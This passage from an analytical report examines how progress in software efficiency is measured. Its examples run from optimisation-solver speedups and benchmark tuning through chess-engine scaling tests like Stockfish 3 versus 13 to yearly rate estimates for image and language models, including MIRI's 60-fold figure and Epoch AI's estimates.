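A time limit longer than 24 hours would probably not have helped the old solvers much, since raising it from two hours to 24 let them solve only 14 more problems. The 50-fold speedup is a fair estimate for someone whose problems were already solvable in 2001. For everyone else, it matters more that most of the test set went from unsolvable to routinely solvable.

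### The 43-million-fold speedup

*Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gives a much larger figure. It says a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. It attributes a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms. The report calls this "just one example", supplied by the mathematician Martin Grötschel, and places it under a heading that says progress in algorithms beats Moore's law.

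The example almost certainly comes from Bixby. Borndörfer and Grötschel's 2012 lecture, *Mathematics of Infrastructure Planning (ADM III)*, acknowledges using much of Bixby's information and some of his slides. The figures match Bixby's production-planning test, in which the 1988 version of CPLEX, started on 13 November 2002, ran for 29.8 days on the same 2 GHz Pentium 4 as the 2003 version. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, to account for the slower machines of 1988, gives 82 years.

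The 43,000 was measured, but the 82 years appears to be a calculation, which assumes that a 1988 computer would have been exactly 1,000 times slower on this problem and could have held it in memory. The second assumption is doubtful, because Koch and colleagues report that even a 1999 computer with 512 megabytes could handle at most about 1.7 million variables, and this problem has almost 1.6 million.

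The bigger difficulty is that the figure describes one problem. Its software ratio is far above Bixby's average for linear programming and about 7,000 times the ratio on the beef-processing problem. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, quote the 43 million and object that a case study cannot support a general claim about algorithms. They used the number of operations needed in the worst case to estimate progress for 125 families of algorithms, each of which solves one kind of problem. For inputs of a million items, the median family improved by 15% a year. But 13% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year, so an arithmetic mean would mostly reflect that small group.

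Larger test sets have also produced very large speedups. Grötschel (2024), in *Optimization and OR*, shows a chart by Bixby in which integer-programming software became 6.4 million times faster between 1991 and 2023, not counting hardware. That is a factor of 1.63 a year, compared with the 1.22 that Koch and colleagues found for 2001 to 2020. The two figures cover different periods and also use different methods, since Bixby's chart again chains together the gains between successive versions.

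### Test sets and tuning

Test collections are biased samples of the problems users solve. People tend to submit a problem because it gave them trouble, so the collections contain too many problems that older solvers found hard. But they lack the models that nobody has built yet because current solvers could not handle them.

The rules for the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark probably favour newer solvers. According to Koch and colleagues, a problem qualified only if at least one solver of the time could solve it within four hours and at least half of the solvers needed ten seconds or more. These rules exclude problems on which too little progress has been made for any solver to succeed. For example, five problems from the 2003 edition were still unsolved in the 2020 comparison and contributed nothing to its averages.

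Developers also tune their solvers to public test sets, keeping a change if it lowers the average time. If they have twenty equally good variants whose average times differ by a few percent through chance, they will release the luckiest one, and its advantage will disappear on new problems. They can also add techniques for a structure that is common in the test set and rare elsewhere, which produces a real speedup on the benchmark but not for most users. Such tuning may explain why OptVerse lost its lead over COPT after Mittelmann reshuffled the problems.

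The choice of average affects how much such tuning raises the result. If a special technique makes one of 240 problems 1,000 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the arithmetic mean of the ratios rises from 1 to about 5.2, while the geometric mean rises by only 3%. The geometric mean protects much less against many small adjustments spread over the whole set.

Koch and colleagues say that developers tuned their solvers considerably for the 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB, which may have inflated the measured progress. The old solvers, released by 2003, could not have benefited from this tuning. Speedups on the two editions looked similar, but this is weak evidence against inflation because developers had tuned for both. A better test would use problems that no developer had seen. Koch and colleagues added three energy-system models that had never appeared in a benchmark, but three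 are too few to measure how much of the gain came from tuning.

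## Matching the old version's level or the new version's

Most solver comparisons don't require choosing a performance level, because a solver either solves a problem or fails to. Chess engines and AI models do better with more computing, so comparing two of them requires choosing a level. The ratio at the old level is how much less computing the new version needs to match the old version's performance, and the ratio at the new level is how much more the old version needs to match the new version's. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that people often conflate the two.

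### When the two ratios agree

Suppose an old training method and two newer ones reach these losses:

| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^19 | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Method A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Method B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The old method reaches a loss of 3.0 with 10^20 FLOP. Methods A and B both get there with 10^19, so each has a ratio of 10 at the old level. Method A needs a tenth of the old method's compute at every loss, so its ratio at the new level is also 10. Method B reaches a loss of 2.7 with 10^20 FLOP. The old method's loss falls by 0.2 with each tenfold increase in compute, so it needs about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP to reach 2.7, and method B's ratio at the new level is 32. With a budget of 10^21 FLOP, method B's ratio is 22 at the old level and 100 at the new level.

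On a logarithmic axis, the ratio is the horizontal distance between the two curves, so it is the same at every level only when one curve is the other shifted sideways, as with method A.

The ratio at the old level can be below one. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this to an algorithm that handles large inputs well but has a large fixed overhead per item. Say the old algorithm takes N² steps for N items and the new one takes 1,000 × N. With 100 items, the new algorithm is ten times slower, and with a million items it is 1,000 times faster. If the old version's curve flattens out before it reaches the new level, no amount of computing is enough, and the ratio at the new level is infinite.

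### Old and new baskets of goods

Statisticians face a similar choice when they measure inflation. Suppose a household buys only bread and phone calls:

| | Price in 2000 | Price in 2020 | Bought in 2000 | Bought in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaf of bread | €2 | €4 | 100 | 100 |
| Minute of calls | €1 | €0.10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The basket from 2000 cost €300 then and €410 in 2020, so prices rose by 37%. The basket from 2020 cost €500 and would have cost €1,200 in 2000, so prices fell by 58%. Economists call an index that uses the old basket a Laspeyres index and one that uses the new basket a Paasche index. Both are correct, but the first applies to someone who still lives as in 2000 and the second to someone who wants today's way of life.

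The two indexes differ because people buy more of whatever has become cheap. Similarly, software developers work on the performance levels that users currently want, so the ratio is usually larger at the new level.

Economists sometimes take the geometric mean of the two indexes, known as the Fisher index, which here gives a fall in prices of about 25%. The same average of method B's ratios, 10 and 32, is about 18, which is not the saving at either level. The comparison with prices is also limited because nobody may ever have run the old software long enough to match the new, whereas a statistician can look up what a phone call cost in 2000.

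### Christiano's two matches

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would measure both ratios. Chess was a convenient subject because it has a long history and a consistent measure of performance. Christiano proposed taking a leading engine from each of two distant years and playing two matches:

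1. The old engine runs on the hardware of its time. The experimenter reduces the new engine's computing until the two are equally strong.
2. The new engine runs on the hardware of its time. The experimenter increases the old engine's computing until the two are equally strong.

Christiano wanted to separate three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The first match measures how much better the software has become at the old engine's task. The second measures that improvement and the adaptation together. If the new engine needed 1% of the old hardware in the first match, and the old engine needed 10,000 times the new hardware in the second, the ratios would be 100 and 10,000. Dividing the second ratio by the first would leave a factor of 100 for adaptation.

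For forecasts of AI, Christiano was most interested in the first source. If research effort suddenly increased without new hardware, software would improve but would have no bigger computers to adapt to.

The first match probably understates what programmers could achieve on old machines, because engine developers now largely tune their programs for current competitions and processors. According to the researcher Hippke, who took up Christiano's questions, running a modern engine unchanged on an old machine may waste a factor of a few.

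### What more computing buys a chess engine

Chess players and engines have ratings on the Elo scale. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and a lead of 200 points means 76%.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, slowed down Stockfish 8, a strong free engine from 2016, to find out how well it would have played on older computers. Hippke estimated that it would have reached world champion Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1994. IBM beat Kasparov in 1997 with Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used speeds measured on actual old processors and moved the estimate from 1994 to 1997. The PC engines actually available at the time reached that level only around 2006.

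The follow-up also gives a scaling curve for Stockfish 8. In this selection from it, each row has one sixteenth of the computing of the row above:

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

At the top, the engine lost only 14 points when its computing was halved, and at the bottom it lost 335. This matches what chess programmers had noticed, according to *The New Chess World Champion*: they once thought that doubling an engine's speed added about 50 points, and a decade later the estimate was nearer 30. An engine on the flat part of its curve needs much more computing to match a slightly stronger rival, which raises the ratio at the new level.

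Engines also differ in how well they play on slow machines. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a large neural network, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points on a 1990s processor. Such networks can beat conventional engines on modern hardware, so they are an example of software adapted to bigger computers.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, measured how much more computing an old engine needs to match a new one's level. He first ran Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed that Rebel was weaker but not by how much. Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Over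 the same period, good desktop processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times faster, from 10 million to 78 million positions per second.

Software's factor of 32 is five doublings and hardware's factor of 8 is three, so software contributed five of the eight doublings, or 63%. Software's halving time was about 19 months, while hardware took about 32 months to double in speed.

Hippke calculated the shares in rating points instead. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from eight times the computing. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on CCRL, a public rating list that covers many engines, and 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of the progress and software the other 50 to 70%.

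The 63% falls inside that range, but Hippke's method probably understates software's share. Both gaps appear to come from games in which the two versions ran at the same speed. In that case they are the contribution of software alone, and the hardware gain comes on top:

| Measure | Software | Hardware | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of computing | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| Points on the CCRL list | 379 | 189 | 67% |
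| Points in Stockfish's own tests | 631 | 189 | 77% |

The gap of 631 is probably inflated, because Stockfish's developers test new versions against old ones. Two versions of one engine search and evaluate positions in much the same way. The newer one tends to find everything the older one finds and a little more, so it can exploit the same weakness repeatedly. Against engines with a different design, the same improvement wins fewer games. Hippke's match result also fits the smaller gap better. If three doublings are worth 189 points, five are worth at most about 315, since each doubling usually adds less than the one before.

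The 32-fold ratio depends less on the rating scale, because it requires only the point where both sides score equally. But it comes from a single pairing of related engines, and Christiano had recommended checking such results against a third engine.

### Fast and slow games

Hippke's games allowed 30 seconds or less, and Hippke assumed that longer games would give the same result. Later tests suggest otherwise. In *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, the developers compare Stockfish 17, from 2024, with Stockfish 14, from 2021. They gave the older version more and more extra time and recorded the newer version's lead in rating points:

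| Time given to Stockfish 14 | Stockfish 17 has 10 seconds | Stockfish 17 has 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Same time | +165 | +164 |
| 4 times as much | +42 | +88 |
| 6 times as much | +7 | +63 |
| 8 times as much | −18 | +46 |

Both versions also got a small amount of extra time for each move. In the short games, Stockfish 14 needed roughly six times as much time to draw level. In the longer games, it was still behind with eight times as much, and the developers' estimate that it would break even at 16 times is an extrapolation.

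In these results, Stockfish 17 needs about ten seconds per game to match what Stockfish 14 does in a minute, so the ratio at the old version's level is about 6. Stockfish 14 would need about 16 minutes to match what Stockfish 17 does in a minute, so the ratio at the new version's level is about 16. Spread over the three years between the versions, these are yearly factors of about 1.8 and 2.4. The Stockfish team uses the lower ratio in its release announcement, telling users of version 14 that they can analyse games "at least 6 times faster" at roughly the same quality.

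Measured in rating points, software progress instead looks smaller in longer games. In the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish 17 is 113 points ahead of Stockfish 14 in short games and only 61 ahead in long ones. Kominek argues in the forum discussion *Real engine ELO* that fast games are more sensitive to differences between engines. In longer games both sides make fewer mistakes, and even a large advantage in computing wins few extra points. Progress therefore looks about half as large in long games as in short ones when measured in rating points, but more than twice as large when measured in computing time.

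### At the level of the 1995 champion

Hippke also supplied data for a comparison over two decades, between Stockfish 8 and Fritz, the engine that won the world computer chess championship in 1995. A team with modern software could have won that championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut its spending on computing by far more than a factor of 1,000. That is about 5.6 doublings from software and more than ten from hardware, so software contributed at most about 36% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

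The conclusion reverses at the level engines had reached by 2015, because Fritz gains so little from extra computing that it is practically impossible to scale it up far enough. The hardware factor stays the same, since a processor's speed does not depend on how well the program plays, but the software ratio becomes enormous. For example, if Fritz needed a million times as much computing to reach that level, software would account for 20 of 30 doublings, or two thirds.

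Both figures are correct. A team in 1995 with software from twenty years later would have needed 50 times less computing power for the championship, however large the ratio is at the modern level. But for someone who wants modern play, a faster computer is no substitute for better software.

Robert Hyatt, who developed the engine Crafty, had also found in 2010 that hardware mattered more than software (*Final results*, posted as bob). On the same computer and against the same opponents, the 2010 version of Crafty scored 360 points more than the 1995 version. Over the same period, hardware had become about 1,000 times faster, or about ten doublings. When Hyatt halved the 1995 version's thinking time, its score fell by 76 points, and when he halved it again, the score fell by another 88. From this he estimated that each doubling of speed added 80 points and ten doublings added 800, about two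 thirds of the combined gain from hardware and software.

The 800-point figure is probably too high. Hyatt slowed the old engine down, which moved it towards the steep part of its curve, and then assumed that speeding it up would bring equal gains. He said he did not particularly trust the figure. Crafty had fallen 200 to 300 points behind the best engine by 2010, so the best software had improved by more than 360 points.

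In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) ran the Komodo 8 engine on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading engine from 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times faster. Komodo won four games and drew two. If the sides had been equal, with wins, draws and losses equally likely, Komodo would have scored at least that well only about 4% of the time. The ratio near the new level was therefore probably above 50 after just eight years. However, Silver measured the speed difference using Komodo, and the modern desktop may have helped Shredder less because Shredder was written for older processors.

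### Knowledge computed on large machines

A modern engine can also play well because somebody did much of the calculation in advance. Opening books list good first moves, and endgame tables give the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. Developers generate these tables by exhaustive calculation on large computers. Christiano wanted to exclude any such aid that took more computing than the old engine's developers could have afforded. Otherwise, the efficiency ratio would include gains that came from hardware rather than from programmers' ideas.

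Opening books and endgame tables matter little. Hippke used neither in the match between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, and estimated that even the largest endgame tables, which take up 140 terabytes, add only about 50 points. In the Stockfish project's tests, tables for up to six pieces added 15 to 17 points to versions 6 to 11 and less than 3 to version 15.

Neural networks are a much larger problem. Since version 12, Stockfish has judged positions with a small network trained on a huge number of positions. The Leela Chess Zero team supplied billions of them for version 14, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. In the Stockfish project's own tournament, version 12 scored 174 to 217 points more than version 11, depending on the openings. The four releases before it together added 207 to 242. The 32-fold ratio between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 includes version 12's gain but leaves out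 the computation used to train the network.

This omission hardly matters to a user, because millions of people can use the network once it is trained. But a team with 1995 computers could not have trained it, so the omission matters a great deal when asking how far better ideas alone could have taken that team. The comparison with Fritz avoids this problem by using Stockfish 8, which has no neural network. Even that version benefited from newer hardware during development, since engine developers routinely test changes by playing thousands of fast games.

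Memory is a smaller distortion. Hippke's first experiment gave the slowed-down Stockfish 8 as much memory as before, although an old PC would have had far less. In the Stockfish project's tests, cutting the memory for storing examined positions from 64 megabytes to 8 lowered Stockfish 15.1's strength by about 11 points in one-minute games, and cutting it to 1 megabyte lowered it by 48. In four-minute games, cutting it from 256 megabytes to 1 lowered it by 95 points. Such losses are probably worth one or two doublings of computing, which would noticeably lower a ratio at the old level but leave most of a 50-fold gain intact.

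### The accuracy threshold in image recognition

The same choice of level lies behind the roughly tenfold difference in pace that Erdil and Besiroglu found on ImageNet. They varied the required top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the network's first guess is right. The last column converts their halving times into yearly factors:

| Accuracy required | Halving time in months | Yearly factor |
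|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

Almost all of the change comes in the last row. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by less than a third. Because 88% was close to the best result of the time, only the newest networks could reach it, and a trend through a few recent networks is unreliable. The last row is therefore not good evidence of a pace that could continue for a year. In the other rows, measured progress is faster at higher levels, as in chess, but the effect is milder.

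Erdil and Besiroglu give the low threshold as one reason why Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months, compared with their own nine. The threshold can explain only part of the difference, because even at 60%, close to AlexNet's accuracy, Erdil and Besiroglu's table has a halving time of less than eight months. Another reason they suggest is that Hernandez and Brown re-implemented old networks with modern software libraries, so the old networks benefited from some of the progress that the comparison was supposed to measure.

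Newer networks may also owe some of their advantage to being adapted to bigger computers. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy with a handwriting-recognition network from 1989. A miniature Vision Transformer, a much newer design, performed poorly when it had only as much computing as the 1989 network, so a comparison at that level would have made the newer design look worse than the old one.

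Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month estimate does not depend on a threshold, because their statistical model covers networks at all levels of accuracy. In the model's main term for progress, each year of better algorithms is equivalent to multiplying every network's training compute by the same factor. This shifts the scaling curve sideways, so the ratios at the old and new levels are equal by assumption, apart from the effect of a small separate term for data.

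## Yearly rates estimated from published AI models

Hernandez and Brown could afford to retrain AlexNet's successors because the networks were small by today's standards. The same experiment is hardly possible for the largest language models. If methods have become ten times as efficient since an older design, that design would need 10^27 FLOP to match a newer model trained with 10^26. A company would have to pay for one of the largest training runs in history to measure that one ratio.

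Researchers therefore usually work with models that already exist. For each model, they need the release date, a measure of performance and the training compute. Developers often keep the compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Few performance tests stay useful for long, because new models soon answer almost every question correctly. Researchers also cannot tell from such data how well a model would have performed under other conditions, for example if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with the same methods but ten times the compute.

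Anson Ho of Epoch AI distinguishes two ways of estimating a yearly rate from these data, "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics". The first fixes a capability level and tracks the least compute that models have used to reach it over time. The second fits an equation that links compute, date and performance. Both methods measure software progress as a whole, including improvements in training data, though researchers usually call the result algorithmic progress.

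### A line through the cheapest models

The first method has four steps:

1. Choose a capability level, such as a score of 50 on a benchmark.
2. Find the first model that reached it.
3. Among later models that reached it, keep each one that used less compute than all its predecessors.
4. Plot the compute of these models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line.

Suppose the first model to score 50 appeared in January 2024 and took 10^25 FLOP to train. A second model reached that score in January 2025 with 10^24 FLOP, and a third in January 2026 with 10^23. A July 2025 model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't count, because an earlier model had already scored 50 with less compute. The least compute used to score 50 therefore falls by a factor of ten a year. This yearly rate describes the ratio at the old level of performance, so it shows how quickly others can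 catch up with an existing capability. It doesn't show how much compute the methods of 2024 would need to match the best model of 2026.

Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each score threshold, Scher fitted a line to the compute needed to reach it over time. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, halving every 2.9 months. A mean of the slopes, weighted by Scher's judgement, gave a yearly fall of 57-fold, or about 60, halving every two months.

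Most of the gap between the median of 16 and the weighted mean of 57 comes from a single threshold. At 45 points, the line fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year, based on six models that appeared within seven months. Without that threshold, the weighted mean drops to about 25, while the median stays at 16.

Critics objected that the result depends on inefficient models such as xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods. If such a model is the first to reach a level, the line starts too high, and the next ordinary competitor looks like a huge advance. When Scher repeated the analysis without either model, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so these two models inflate the weighted mean but do not explain the fast rate.

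Removing them does not fully answer the objection. OpenAI's o1 came out before Grok 3, performed about as well and may have used less compute, but the data set left it out for lack of a good compute estimate. Underestimating a model's compute also matters more than overestimating it. The method keeps the models that used the least compute, so a model with an underestimate can set the trend, while one with an overestimate usually drops out. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of 200-fold a year because Epoch's database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.

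Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the same approach to check an estimate they had made with an equation. They placed models on a common capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and looked at ten overlapping bands. Six of them show how unstable the results are:

| Capability band | Models in the band | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
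| 0.8 to 1.1 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.9 to 1.2 | 11 | 3 |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 9 | 400 |
| 1.3 to 1.6 | 7 | 300 |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | 12 | 10 |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | 8 | 2 |

Moving the band from 1.3 to 1.4 changes the estimated yearly rate from 300 to 10. The median rate across all ten bands is 10, but Ho and colleagues considered the method quite unreliable.

### Grok 4 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two models performed similarly, but GPT-5 used around a fifth as much training compute. The efficiency ratio R is therefore 5 and the interval T is a twelfth of a year, so the yearly factor, R^(1/T), is 5^12, or about 244 million.

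The ratio of 5 mostly reflects a gap between two companies that was already there when Grok 4 came out. Converting it to a yearly rate means counting the whole gap as one month's progress and assuming the same progress in each of the next eleven months, which gives an implausible improvement of 244 million times a year.

The same error distorts the yearly rate less over a longer interval. Suppose software really improves threefold a year, and the company with the later model is also five times as efficient as the company with the earlier one. The measured yearly factor is then 3 × 5^(1/T), where T is the number of years between the models. This is about 730 million over one month, 15 over one year, 5.1 over three years and 3.5 over ten years.

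This problem also affects fitted lines that cover only a few months. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, Grok 4 became the first to reach 50 points, and the line at that level fell by a factor of more than 10^16 a year. Scher disregarded the result. The 30,000-fold line is a milder case. It starts with Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute.

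### An equation for compute, date and performance

The second method uses models at all levels of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, produced the estimate that later work cites most often. They started from an equation for the loss of a language model:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. The loss falls towards a floor, E, as either grows. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from data. To account for better software, they multiplied N and D by factors that grow by a fixed percentage every year. A 2020 model with one billion parameters might then do as well as a 2018 model with two billion.

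Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the gains from using parameters and data more efficiently multiply. For example, if better methods halved the number of parameters needed for a given loss every 24 months and the amount of text needed every 12 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of English text, and had all the information they needed for about 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. They compared around 90 versions of the equation by leaving out part of the data and testing how well each version predicted it. The version they chose gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. That corresponds to a yearly factor of 2.7 (range 1.8 to 6.3), which people often round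 to three.

The estimate covers pre-training, the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or reason step by step. When Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data, the central estimate stayed at about three, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 64, which corresponds to halving times from about 20 months down to two.

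Estimating the rate with an equation avoids the arbitrary choice of a capability level. But *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* notes that this method needs a lot of data and assumes a particular form of scaling curve, which is unlikely to be exactly right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the method to how economists estimate multifactor productivity, which is to subtract the growth that more inputs can explain and attribute the rest to better technology. If they misjudge the effect of the inputs, their estimate of technology's contribution will also be wrong.

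This is a serious risk in AI because compute and software have improved together. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose every model had followed that trend exactly while the loss fell by 0.1 a year. The extra compute could then account for all of the improvement, half of it or almost none, and the equation would fit equally well in each case. Researchers can separate the two causes only with data from models that depart from the trend, such as small recent ones and large old ones.

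### Differences between laboratories

The equation used by Ho and colleagues gives all models from the same date the same software quality. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this is hard to believe because it would mean that no company had better algorithms than its competitors or than universities. The resulting estimate of progress can be too high or too low, depending on whether laboratories with better software use more or less compute than others.

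Suppose laboratory B uses ten times as much compute as laboratory A in the same year, and its software is also twice as efficient. B's model is then as good as if B had used A's software with 20 times A's compute. A researcher who cannot see the difference in software attributes B's whole advantage to the tenfold difference in compute, and so overestimates the effect of compute. The researcher then attributes too much of the progress over the years to growth in compute and too little to software.

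Now suppose B's software is five times as efficient and B uses a fifth of A's compute, which makes both models perform equally well. Compute then seems to make no difference, so the researcher attributes almost all progress over the years to software, and the estimate is too high.

Both patterns are plausible. The organisations with the largest training runs may have the best engineers. But a company that already leads because of better methods has less reason to pay for a bigger run.

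Whitfill simulated the effect using the data-set sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues had collected. In the simulation, models' true data efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.45. The method's estimate of that factor was 1.18 when the correlation between software quality and data-set size was 0.5, and 2.5 when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

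Whitfill also looked for signs of the bias in the real estimates. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the exponent β, which describes how strongly more data reduces the loss, is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04. As a first approximation, this difference suggests that they overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. If the same correction applied to their whole estimate, the halving time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months.

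That correction is probably much too large. The equation in the experiments includes the floor, E, while the version that Ho and colleagues chose leaves it out. If only 15% of a model's loss lies above the floor, and that part falls with an exponent of 0.37, the total loss falls with an exponent of about 0.06. Leaving out the floor can therefore explain most of the gap between 0.37 and 0.04. It also shrinks the yearly effect of better software in the same proportion, so the estimated rate of progress hardly changes. Whitfill's general argument still holds, but the ninefold figure is weak evidence of the size of the bias.

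### Measuring the effect of compute within model families

One way to reduce this bias is to estimate the effect of compute only from models that share the same methods. Developers often release a family of models trained in the same way at several sizes. Comparing models within a family shows the effect of more compute when the software stays the same.

To estimate yearly rates, Ho and colleagues first built a common capability scale from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the difference between the two. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The scale can be used to compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests.

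They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k measures the effect of compute, and b measures the quality of the software. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, k averaged 0.168. At that slope, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Matching a year of software improvement therefore takes about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)). The calculation left out models known to be distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a larger model.

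Because the slope k is in the exponent, small differences in it greatly change the estimated yearly factor. The Llama 2 family has a slope of 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 has a slope of 0.12 and a yearly factor of 20. Across the three families, the uncertainty in the yearly factor spans 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed so much.

Other analyses of the same data gave different yearly factors. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models with known compute, the factor fell to 2.7. That is probably too low, because newer models have both more compute and better software, which makes compute look more effective than it is. Estimating the effects of compute and release date in a single regression gave a factor of 20, with a 95% interval from 7 to 40.

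*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses time horizons instead of benchmark scores. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

The calculation can be followed with round numbers:

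1. A doubling every seven months makes the time horizon grow 3.3-fold a year.
2. Within a model family, ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.
3. At that slope, growing 3.3-fold takes about 14 times as much effective compute.
4. If actual training compute grew fourfold a year, software must have contributed the remaining factor of about 3.5.

Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate is also about 3.5, with a 95% interval from 2 to 37. An advantage of the method is that time horizons reflect post-training. But the slope in the second step comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and it showed signs of flattening for the largest models.

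### Benchmark choice and gaming

The choice of benchmarks affects which improvements count as progress. The Artificial Analysis index that Scher used includes tasks in which a model operates software tools. Few developers trained models for such tasks in 2023, so older models do badly on them. The resulting rate is useful to someone who wants current capabilities with fewer resources, but it overstates the fall in resources needed to do what people wanted from models in 2023.

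The choice of benchmarks seems to matter less for the scale built by Ho and colleagues. They dropped random subsets of the 38 benchmarks 100 times. The capability of the best models rose by a median of 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The effect of compute, k, is a much larger source of uncertainty.

Developers can also inflate scores by training for particular benchmarks or reporting only their best results. This would make the estimated rate of progress too high only if the inflation had increased over time, because a constant amount would raise the scores of old and new models alike.

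To check whether developers were gaming benchmarks, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one of eight major developers had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later to keep the two groups similar in difficulty. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant.

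Even a gap of 0.12 units matters for an efficiency ratio, because at a slope of 0.168 it is equivalent to doubling training compute. If all of this gaming had begun within one year, it would reduce that year's apparent sixfold gain to threefold. If the gaming had instead increased gradually over several years, its effect on the yearly rate would be small. The test could also have missed some gaming, since a developer may train for a benchmark without publishing a score on it.

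### The estimates side by side

| Source | What is held fixed | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet, at any level (equation) | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 models | Loss on standard texts, at any level (equation) | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3, later 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, benchmark scale | Capability, at any level (equation) | 6 | 1 to 50 |
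| Ho and colleagues, benchmark scale | Capability within a narrow band (line) | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI | Minimum score on an index of ten benchmarks (line) | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted mean) | 2 to 30,000 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks, at any level (equation) | 3.5 | 2 to 37 |

The ranges are not directly comparable because some are 95% confidence intervals, while those for the two line methods show how much the results vary across capability levels.

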